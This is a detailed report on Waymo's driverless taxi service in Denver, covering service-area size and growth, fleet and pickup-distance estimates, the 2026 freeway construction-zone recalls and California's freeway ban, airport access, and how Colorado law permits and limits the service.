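Two weeks later the figure was 60 square miles, but Prentzel (2026) described the edges with the same landmarks. Waymo may have filled in some notches in the jagged border. Bonelli may also have been rounding, since he also gave 50 square miles as the usual starting size in any city. So the change from 50 to 60 is weak evidence that the area had already begun to grow.

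Axios described the 60 square miles as running roughly from Cory-Merrill to North Washington and from Villa Park to City Park. City Park is a couple of miles west of Central Park, so the two accounts differ on the eastern edge, though the jagged border may explain this too.

The area also includes Ball Arena and Empower Field at Mile High, a football stadium that seats about 76,000 people. Fifty vans picking up four passengers each after a game would carry 200 people.

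### How much of Denver that is

Prentzel wrote that the service covers most but not all of the city. Denver's airport takes up about 53 of the city's about 153 square miles of land.

| | Land area | Share covered by 50 sq mi | Share covered by 60 sq mi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver with the airport | 153 sq mi | 33% | 39% |
| Denver without the airport | 100 sq mi | 50% | 60% |

Waymo's area therefore covers "most of the city" only if the airport is left out, which is reasonable because the airport is mostly runways and open grassland. But the real share is a little under 60%, since some of Waymo's area is outside Denver. It appears to include part of Glendale, a small separate city that Denver surrounds, and it includes North Washington, which is in neighboring Adams County.

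Land area is also an imperfect measure of who can use the service. The central neighborhoods are dense and have many of the places people want to go. But Montbello and Green Valley Ranch in the northeast, Bear Valley in the southwest and Hampden in the southeast are residential districts outside the boundaries that the two news outlets described, so people who live there can't take a Waymo home from downtown.

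### "Land and expand"

Bonelli called Waymo's approach "land and expand". The company opens in about 50 square miles, usually covering most of downtown and the surrounding neighborhoods, and enlarges the area as it gains confidence. He said areas then grow "exponentially" and gave Phoenix, now at 350 square miles, as an example.

The table compares Phoenix with Los Angeles and Austin. The opening sizes, and the later sizes for Los Angeles and Austin, are the ones Waymo gave at the time.

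| City | Area at opening | Later area | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | about 50 sq mi, October 2020 | 350 sq mi, August 2026 | almost six years |
| Los Angeles | 63 sq mi, March 2024 | over 120 sq mi, June 2025 | 15 months |
| Austin | 37 sq mi, March 2025 | 90 sq mi, July 2025 | four months |
| Denver | 60 sq mi, September 2026 | no expansion announced | three months so far |

Waymo's service area in Phoenix grew by an average of about 50 square miles a year. At that pace, the Denver service area would reach 100 square miles, the size of the city without its airport, around June 2027. At Austin's pace, it would more than double by January.

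None of those cities gets much snow, though, so they are poor guides to Denver's first winter. Waymo has good reasons to wait until spring to expand, since every added neighborhood brings more side streets that the city may not plow, more places where a van can get stuck, and longer drives for recovery crews. Waymo does not appear to have announced any expansion in Denver by early December 2026.

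Sandy Karp told Westword in July that Waymo would "gradually expand our service and fleet", and Waymo wrote much the same about all its cities when it opened in Denver. Neither statement included a size or date for the expansion. According to The Colorado Sun, the decision to expand may depend on customer demand and on whether the company can meet its safety goals.

Colorado law already lets Waymo drive throughout the state, so the company drew the Denver boundary itself. In California, it needs state approval to expand its area. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Waymo's permit had covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. Regulators enlarged both areas in November 2025, but Waymo gave no timetable for serving the new places, so approval can come well before service.

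### Why the fleet has to grow with the map

If Waymo enlarges the area without adding vans, riders wait longer, because the nearest free van is farther away. Suppose n idle vans are at random points in an area A. The chance that none of them is within a distance r of a rider is exp(−πr²n/A), where πr² is the area of a circle around the rider. Adding up this chance over every distance gives the average distance to the nearest van:

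mean distance = ∫₀^∞ exp(−πr²n/A) dr = 0.5√(A/n)

The distance doubles if the area quadruples and halves if the number of idle vans quadruples. The table applies the formula to Denver's opening area, an area the size of the city without its airport, and one as large as Phoenix's.

| Idle vans | 60 sq mi | 100 sq mi | 350 sq mi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 mi | 1.6 mi | 3.0 mi |
| 24 | 0.8 mi | 1.0 mi | 1.9 mi |
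| 60 | 0.5 mi | 0.6 mi | 1.2 mi |
| 140 | 0.3 mi | 0.4 mi | 0.8 mi |

In August Waymo had a "couple dozen" vans in Denver. If 24 were idle, the nearest would be 0.8 miles from a rider on average. If the same 24 vans were spread over 350 square miles, the average distance would be 1.9 miles, and Waymo would need 140 idle vans to bring it back to 0.8 miles.

These are straight-line distances. Trips on a street grid are about a quarter longer, so at 10 mph a van from a fleet of 24 would take an average of six minutes to reach a rider in the opening area and 14 minutes in the larger one. If snow halves the vans' speed, both times double, even if every van stays in service.

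Most vans aren't idle at busy times, though. If Waymo had fifty vans at launch and one in five was free, ten would be available and the nearest would be 1.2 miles from a rider. With three hundred vans spread over 350 square miles and the same share free, the distance would be the same. By this measure, the "hundreds" of Ojais that Bonelli said Waymo planned for Colorado could serve an area the size of Phoenix's about as well as "dozens" serve the present one.

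They would probably do somewhat worse in practice. A bigger area allows longer trips, which keep vans occupied for longer and leave fewer free. But Waymo can send idle vans to wait where it expects customers, which shortens pickups downtown, though it leaves fewer vans near the edges.

Waymo invites riders in stages, which limits demand and can also keep waits down. The Colorado Sun described Waymo's variable fares as another way to manage demand with a fixed number of vehicles. Bonelli gave no date for reaching "hundreds" of vans and no more exact number.

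### Depots

Waymo was still preparing its Denver depots in August, and a fleet of hundreds would need many more parking spaces and chargers.

A larger area also needs depots in more places. In a square of 350 square miles with one depot at the center, a van in the corner would be almost 19 miles from its charger by street, compared with almost eight miles in the opening area. At 10 mph in a storm, the drive back would take nearly two hours. Waymo could avoid such long drives by opening a depot in each new part of the area before it carries riders there.

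### The June recall over freeway construction zones

Freeways matter more as a service area grows, because trips get longer. Freeway driving is simpler than city driving in some ways, because there are no traffic lights or pedestrians at the curb. But roadworks can close lanes that the stored map shows as open, and a car that doesn't detect the closure may enter the closed lane at high speed.

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of the road in spring 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

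Waymo identified two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second is harder to fix, because swerving around something in the lane may be right unless it takes the car into an area where people are working.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation Driver. New software gave construction zones higher priority and slowed a car that detected it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help. It started installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

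### California's ban and the November recalls

The problem recurred after the fix. According to Rivers, Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two episodes that California's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

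The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, not just in California, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists in the driver's seat.

There were eleven episodes in 40 days, only months after a recall meant to solve the same problem, so it is hard to accept a Waymo spokesperson's description of them as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo hasn't said how many freeway miles its cars drove in that time, so outsiders can't calculate how rare the mistake was. But the mistake happened again after a fix, which suggests that the company had not fully understood the cause.

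Waymo announced two more recalls on Friday 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to by hand. Both covered fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault when it filed that recall. At the end of November it was still working on the freeway fault and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for a decision.

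### Whether Denver's vans used freeways

Public rides in Denver appear never to have used freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving, and Potter names the same five. The nationwide pause therefore did not reduce service for Denver riders.

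The June recall also suggests that the Ojai could not yet drive itself on freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that the systems outside the recall were "not capable of driverless freeway operation". The filing does not name the Ojai, but InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported that the recall covered robotaxis with the fifth-generation Driver, and the Ojai has the sixth. That would also explain why Waymo said in July that the recall would not delay its plans for Denver.

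By November the freeway recall included sixth-generation vehicles. Waymo may have enabled freeway driving on some Ojais over the summer, or it may have recalled every vehicle whose software contained the fault, even those that didn't use freeways. Either way, the recall isn't evidence that a driverless Ojai had been on a Denver freeway. Waymo does not appear to have said whether specialists have tested the Ojai on freeways there.

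The hand-signal recall was more immediately relevant to Denver. Police direct traffic by hand around stadiums after games, and may do so at a crash on an icy street or at an intersection where a storm has cut the power. A van that moves too early could hit a pedestrian or an officer.

Interstates 25 and 70 run through central Denver, but most trips within a 60-square-mile area are short enough to make on ordinary streets. Freeways save more time on longer trips. A 15-mile trip takes 16 minutes at 55 mph and 36 minutes at 25 mph.

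Snow also makes freeway driving harder. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a van needs about 183 meters to brake to a stop from 60 mph and 32 meters from 25 mph. A minimal risk stop is also more dangerous on a freeway, because other vehicles are traveling faster and plows may have pushed snow onto the shoulder. A fix that satisfies California would show that the cars can handle cones and police, but Waymo would still have to test them on snowy freeways before offering freeway trips in a Denver winter.

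### Trips to the airport

Waymo has wanted to serve Denver International Airport since it arrived in the city. In September 2025, Suzanne Philion, then its vice president of marketing, communications and public affairs, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the company was in an "ongoing conversation" with the airport. Airport spokesperson Michael Konopasek was more reserved, saying the airport would work with Waymo "to understand the operation" when the company was ready.

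A year later the talks had made little visible progress. In August 2026 the airport said it was "engaging in conversations with Waymo", and on opening day it said no date had been set. Waymo needs a permit and must register as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do.

Other airports suggest how long the next steps could take. In September 2025 Waymo gained approval at San Jose's airport and a permit to begin testing at San Francisco's. In San Francisco, it planned to start with human drivers, then run driverless trips before offering public rides. Less than a year later, by August 2026, Waymo was carrying riders to both airports. If Denver took as long, a permit in January 2027 would lead to public rides by the end of that year.

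But Denver's airport is farther out, about 25 miles from downtown and well beyond the service area's eastern edge. The usual route follows Interstate 70 and then Peña Boulevard, a fast, divided road with interchanges instead of traffic lights. A van could take ordinary streets for much of the way but would still need Peña Boulevard to reach the terminal. If Waymo treats that road as a freeway, which seems likely, a permit alone won't be enough to serve the airport while the pause lasts.

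San Francisco had a milder version of this problem in May. SFist (2026) reported that riders couldn't take a Waymo to the airport by freeway over the holiday weekend. That airport is only about 13 miles from downtown, though, and ordinary streets also lead there.

Winter adds to the difficulty of driving in Denver. Peña Boulevard crosses open plains, where wind can blow snow across the road long after a snowfall ends. The plains also have fewer buildings for the lidar to match against the stored map.

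Airport trips would also take up much of the fleet. At 25 mph on ordinary streets, a round trip from downtown takes two hours, so fifty vans doing nothing else could complete only 25 round trips an hour. Using freeways would roughly double that number. Even with a permit, Waymo would need many more vans to offer airport rides without lengthening waits in the city.

For now, a rider can take a Waymo to Union Station, in the LoDo district, and catch a train that reaches the airport in about 37 minutes.

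## Who can permit, limit or stop the service in Colorado

Colorado has no agency that tests self-driving cars before they go on the road. A company judges for itself whether its system can obey traffic law, and it needs a state permit only when it starts charging for rides. Denver's city government has little control over either step.

### What the 2017 law allows

Waymo may drive in Colorado under the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017), which lets anyone use an automated driving system that can comply with every state and federal law that applies to what it is doing. The system must be able to do all the driving without human supervision, but it may do so "on a part-time or full-time basis".

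The term "part-time" matters in winter because a system that can't handle deep snow still qualifies if it stays off the road in those conditions. Waymo can therefore set its own weather limits in Denver and keep them private, which EU law wouldn't fully allow. If its vans drive on ice, they must follow the same rules as other vehicles, including Colorado's requirement to drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions.

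The law exempts automated systems from rules that make sense only for a human, such as having a driver's license. It sets no test for a system that can comply with the other rules. If a driverless van slides into someone, existing state, federal and common law determine who is liable.

Lawmakers gave safety as their main reason for permitting automated driving. More than 600 people had died on Colorado's roads in 2016, and lawmakers estimated in the bill's opening section that automated driving could cut deaths by up to 90% because human error contributes to most crashes. That estimate is optimistic because computers can also make mistakes. Nine years later, the wording of the permission had not changed, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Colorado § 42-4-242* (2026).

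### Why Denver can't ban the cars

The first version of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB17-213* (2017) would have stopped local authorities from doing anything to "burden, regulate, or prohibit" self-driving vehicles. The final version prevents local governments and state agencies from setting standards for an automated driving system that differ from those for a human driver, but it has no explicit rule against bans.

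A city ban on driverless cars would almost certainly break that rule, because human drivers face no such ban. Denver could presumably close a steep, icy street to all traffic, but not to Waymo alone. The city's transportation department told CBS News Colorado that it had no regulatory role as long as Waymo could follow traffic laws.

The final wording also restricts state agencies, so the state would have difficulty writing special snow rules for robotaxis even if it wanted them.

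### When a car can't comply

A company needs approval from the Colorado State Patrol and the state's Department of Transportation to test a system that can't obey every applicable law. Testing such a system without approval is a class B traffic infraction. *Summary of Legislation 2026* (O'Connor, 2026) lists a bill that puts parking in a bike lane in the same category.

The State Patrol's power to seize vehicles is a stronger deterrent. An officer with probable cause can impound or immobilize a car until the company gets approval or signs a sworn statement that it will stop using the system without approval.

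Colorado requires approval to test a self-driving system only if the system can't comply with the law. A task force of transportation and public-safety officials reviews the applications. Shoshana Lew, the state's transportation director, acknowledged in an interview republished by Government Technology that the task force only gives advice. The Sum & Substance's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation* (2025) overstates the task force's power by stating that it must approve any self-driving vehicle that seeks to test in the state.

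Its past approvals include driverless shuttles to a train station and trucks that shield road crews from traffic. In 2021 it also supported a shuttle service in Golden, west of Denver, run by the French company EasyMile. The shuttles seldom went faster than 10 mph, stalled at roundabouts and had several collisions, and the service ended in less than a year.

Waymo relies on the rule for systems capable of complying with the law. Critics could cite its November recall over police hand signals, since drivers must obey an officer directing traffic and some of its cars didn't. Waymo could reply that human drivers also make mistakes and that "capable" doesn't mean perfect. The law doesn't define "capable". It also requires approval only to "test" a system that can't comply, so it is unclear how the power to impound cars would apply to a paid service.

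### Permission to charge fares

Waymo needs permission from the Colorado Public Utilities Commission, a three-member board, to charge passengers. The commission's *Rules Regulating Transportation by Motor Vehicle* divides passenger services into several classes. Taxis are common carriers, luxury limousines are "limited regulation" carriers, and companies such as Uber and Lyft have a class of their own.

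The commission planned to license Waymo and require insurance, according to Hoodline's *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (2026), which credits The Denver Post. The commission also planned to require a report within 30 days of any crash that injured someone or caused more than $5,000 in property damage.

Those reports would miss much of what could go wrong in winter. A van that gets stuck on a hill for an hour, or blocks a snowplow, may cause no injury or damage. Thirty days is also a long time in a snow season, and the commission might not learn about an early December crash until January.

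The commission can make safety rules for carriers, penalize violations and act against a carrier's permit, as the section headings in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 40-10.1-203* indicate. It is therefore the agency best placed to halt paid rides. But taking away Waymo's permit wouldn't stop it from driving empty vans around Denver. California's motor vehicle department, by contrast, could order Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways.

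The ban on separate standards also applies to the commission because it is a state agency. The commission could probably require winter tires on every commercial passenger vehicle, but it would have trouble defending a rule that requires only driverless taxis to stop operating at two inches of snow.

### Whether officials waited for snow

Hoodline reported on 3 March 2026 that state regulators and local leaders would not approve full commercial service until they saw how the cars handled ice and snow. This claim is probably wrong. Hoodline labels the article as AI-assisted, names no official who set such a condition, and doesn't credit the claim to The Denver Post.

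Commission spokeswoman Megan Castle said the commission would begin overseeing Waymo's operations after the company started carrying passengers. Waymo did not need Denver's approval, and requiring Waymo to pass a special snow test would have conflicted with the 2017 law.

Waymo opened to the public on 1 September, and Denver's last measurable snow had fallen in May. Officials could have watched its test cars in the big March storm, though those cars still had specialists at the wheel. No agency appears to have announced that it watched them, or that it was satisfied with Waymo's winter driving.

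### The taxi companies' challenge

Just before the opening, Axios reported that Colorado taxi companies had challenged part of Waymo's state permitting, arguing that driverless vehicles create unfair competition and raise safety concerns. The challenge did not stop the launch. Waymo does not appear to have answered it publicly, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

The type of permit affects whether competitors can object, but Axios didn't name the permit in dispute. According to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Passenger Carrier FAQs*, limited regulation permits last one year, and the commission issues them without public notice or objections from existing carriers. Uber Black drivers use one of these, the luxury limousine permit, whose holders may not operate like taxis.

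Existing companies can have much more influence over other permits. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such restrictions, represented a Steamboat Springs man who wanted to start a transportation business. Its *Entrepreneur Asks Colorado Supreme Court to Hear Challenge to Transportation Monopoly* (2023) argued that state law gave established companies a veto over new competitors. Colorado has a separate category for taxis in large markets, so Denver's companies may not have the same power.

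If the taxi companies filed a formal objection, Waymo had probably applied for something other than a limited regulation permit. Or the companies may have argued that Waymo had that permit but was actually running a taxi service.

Their complaint about competition has some basis. O'Connor lists several bills that lawmakers passed in 2026 that put new duties on companies with human drivers, including wider background checks and, for some ride-hailing companies, technology to catch people impersonating a driver. Waymo avoids those costs. But the checks exist to protect passengers from dangerous drivers, so it seems fair not to apply them to a driverless van. The safety complaint is harder to support on dry roads, where Waymo has a much better record than human drivers, but the question is still unresolved for snow.

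### Driving anywhere, or only in Denver

In August, The Colorado Sun wrote that the 2017 law lets Waymo drive anywhere in Colorado. The same article cited State Patrol spokesperson Sherri Mendez as saying that Waymo had an agreement to operate only in the city of Denver.

The newspaper is right about the 2017 law, which has no geographic limit and doesn't require a company to get the Patrol's agreement if its system can comply. Mendez may have meant a voluntary arrangement covering the places where Waymo planned to start. Such an arrangement couldn't follow the city limits exactly, because Waymo's service area extends slightly beyond them.

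The right to drive is also separate from permission to sell rides. The 2017 law lets Waymo send an empty van to Boulder, but Waymo needs the commission's permission to charge someone for the trip. Denver's airport requires a further permit to pick up passengers there.

### Who gets the ticket

A Waymo that parks illegally in Denver can get a ticket, because the vehicle's owner pays parking tickets. A ticket for running a red light normally goes to the driver. Mendez said officers can pull over a driverless Waymo but can't issue a citation, because Colorado law doesn't count operating companies as "drivers".

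Denver police handle moving violations in the city, and a spokesman for Denver's Department of Public Safety told The Colorado Sun that he could find none issued to Waymo. The lack of citations is consistent with the Patrol's view, but it doesn't show whether city police think they could issue one.

In *Colorado requires drivers to be responsible*, the Colorado State Patrol warned motorists that officers would still cite a human driver who broke the law with automation switched on. By that reasoning, police could have ticketed a Waymo specialist at the wheel in the spring, but Waymo took the specialists out of its cars in July, leaving police with nobody to ticket.

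The fines would mean little to Waymo, but citations also create a public record. If a van slid through a stop sign on ice and hit nothing, there might be no ticket or crash report. Traffic cameras could supply some of the missing records, because they identify a car by its license plate.

Police and firefighters also have to deal with driverless cars in their way. In August, Denver's fire department was planning training with Waymo on keeping the cars from blocking an emergency response.

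### Who supports the service and who objects

Governor Jared Polis and Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, welcomed Waymo, and Westword reported that their reason was road safety. Polis also wanted Colorado to attract new technology. Amy Ford, Denver's transportation director, said the city was excited to have Waymo as part of its future transport system.

Ford also said the mayor wants shared transit that takes single-occupant cars off the road. An Ojai carrying one passenger does little for that goal, and an empty one on its way to a pickup adds to traffic.

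Kevin Bommer, who directs the Colorado Municipal League, an association of cities and towns, objected in late 2025 that nobody was clearly in charge. If a city asked him whom to contact at the state, he said, "I wouldn't know where to send them." He wanted independent state oversight before the service opened. At the time, city and state officials couldn't say how Waymo would handle riders' data or whether police would use its recordings, and Denver's transportation officials didn't know where Waymo kept its cars.

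Lew replied that light regulation was appropriate until self-driving cars were established, and that the commission and other agencies would eventually oversee them together. Her argument was stronger when Waymo had a dozen test cars in Denver than it is now that the public is riding. The commission's role gives Bommer part of what he wanted, but the commission mainly regulates transport businesses and is not an expert on automated driving.

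Colorado Independent Drivers United, a union of taxi, ride-hailing and delivery drivers, called Waymo a "direct threat to drivers' jobs". The number of jobs at risk depends on the size of the fleet. Fifty vans giving about 1,000 rides a day would do roughly the work of 67 drivers giving 15 rides each, and at the same rate 300 vans would do the work of roughly 400 drivers. Fewer jobs than that would be lost, because some of the rides would be new trips.

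Supporters often point to benefits for disabled people. The 2017 law cites their access to goods and services as a reason for statewide rules, and Kay Kelly, a state transportation official, has argued that self-driving cars could restore independence to people who can't drive. The service may greatly help a blind person who can walk to the curb, but someone who needs help folding a wheelchair or crossing a snowbank can be worse off without a driver.

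In the Colorado Polling Institute's August survey of 400 likely Denver voters, 58% of those who hadn't ridden in a self-driving taxi said they were unlikely to try one and 32% said they were likely to, according to Axios. The margin of error is about five percentage points. Even a third of Denver's adults is well over 100,000 people, far more than a few dozen vans can serve. The question was about personal use, and people who would never ride in a Waymo may not object to others doing so. The poll was also taken before public rides began and before any snow.

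### Bills in 2026 and 2027

O'Connor's summary lists no new Colorado law for robotaxis in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly passed House Bill 26-1286, which would have amended the 2017 law to require a human in large self-driving commercial vehicles. It covered vehicles weighing 26,001 pounds or more, so it would not have affected the Ojai. Polis vetoed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy (2026).

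Polis had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, after 55 of 65 representatives and 27 of 35 senators voted for it. The Teamsters union had asked for that bill in the Senate, and its supporters cited safety and jobs. Polis objected that Colorado would become the first state with such a ban. The votes suggest many lawmakers are willing to restrict driverless vehicles, at least heavy ones. Polis leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide on any bill from the next session.

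In House Bill 26-1326, lawmakers also extended the Public Utilities Commission until September 2033 and required it to study how Colorado regulates common and contract carriers. The study could cover how to classify driverless taxis, which could eventually affect Waymo, though O'Connor's summary doesn't mention robotaxis in connection with the study.

Doerfler (2026), in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*, reported on 4 December that state lawmakers were looking at how to ticket driverless cars and what help disabled riders may need to board them. A ticketing law could simply make the operating company legally responsible for moving violations. Help with boarding would be harder to provide, because Waymo might have to send someone to meet the van.

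Congress could limit Colorado's power to regulate the service. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* describes a federal bill that would stop states from prohibiting automated driving systems "in whole or in part". The bill could block a requirement for a human in the cab, but probably not a law that only decides who receives a traffic ticket. Smart Cities Dive reports that Republican Brett Guthrie and Democrat Frank Pallone both said at a January hearing that draft federal legislation for self-driving cars needed more time.
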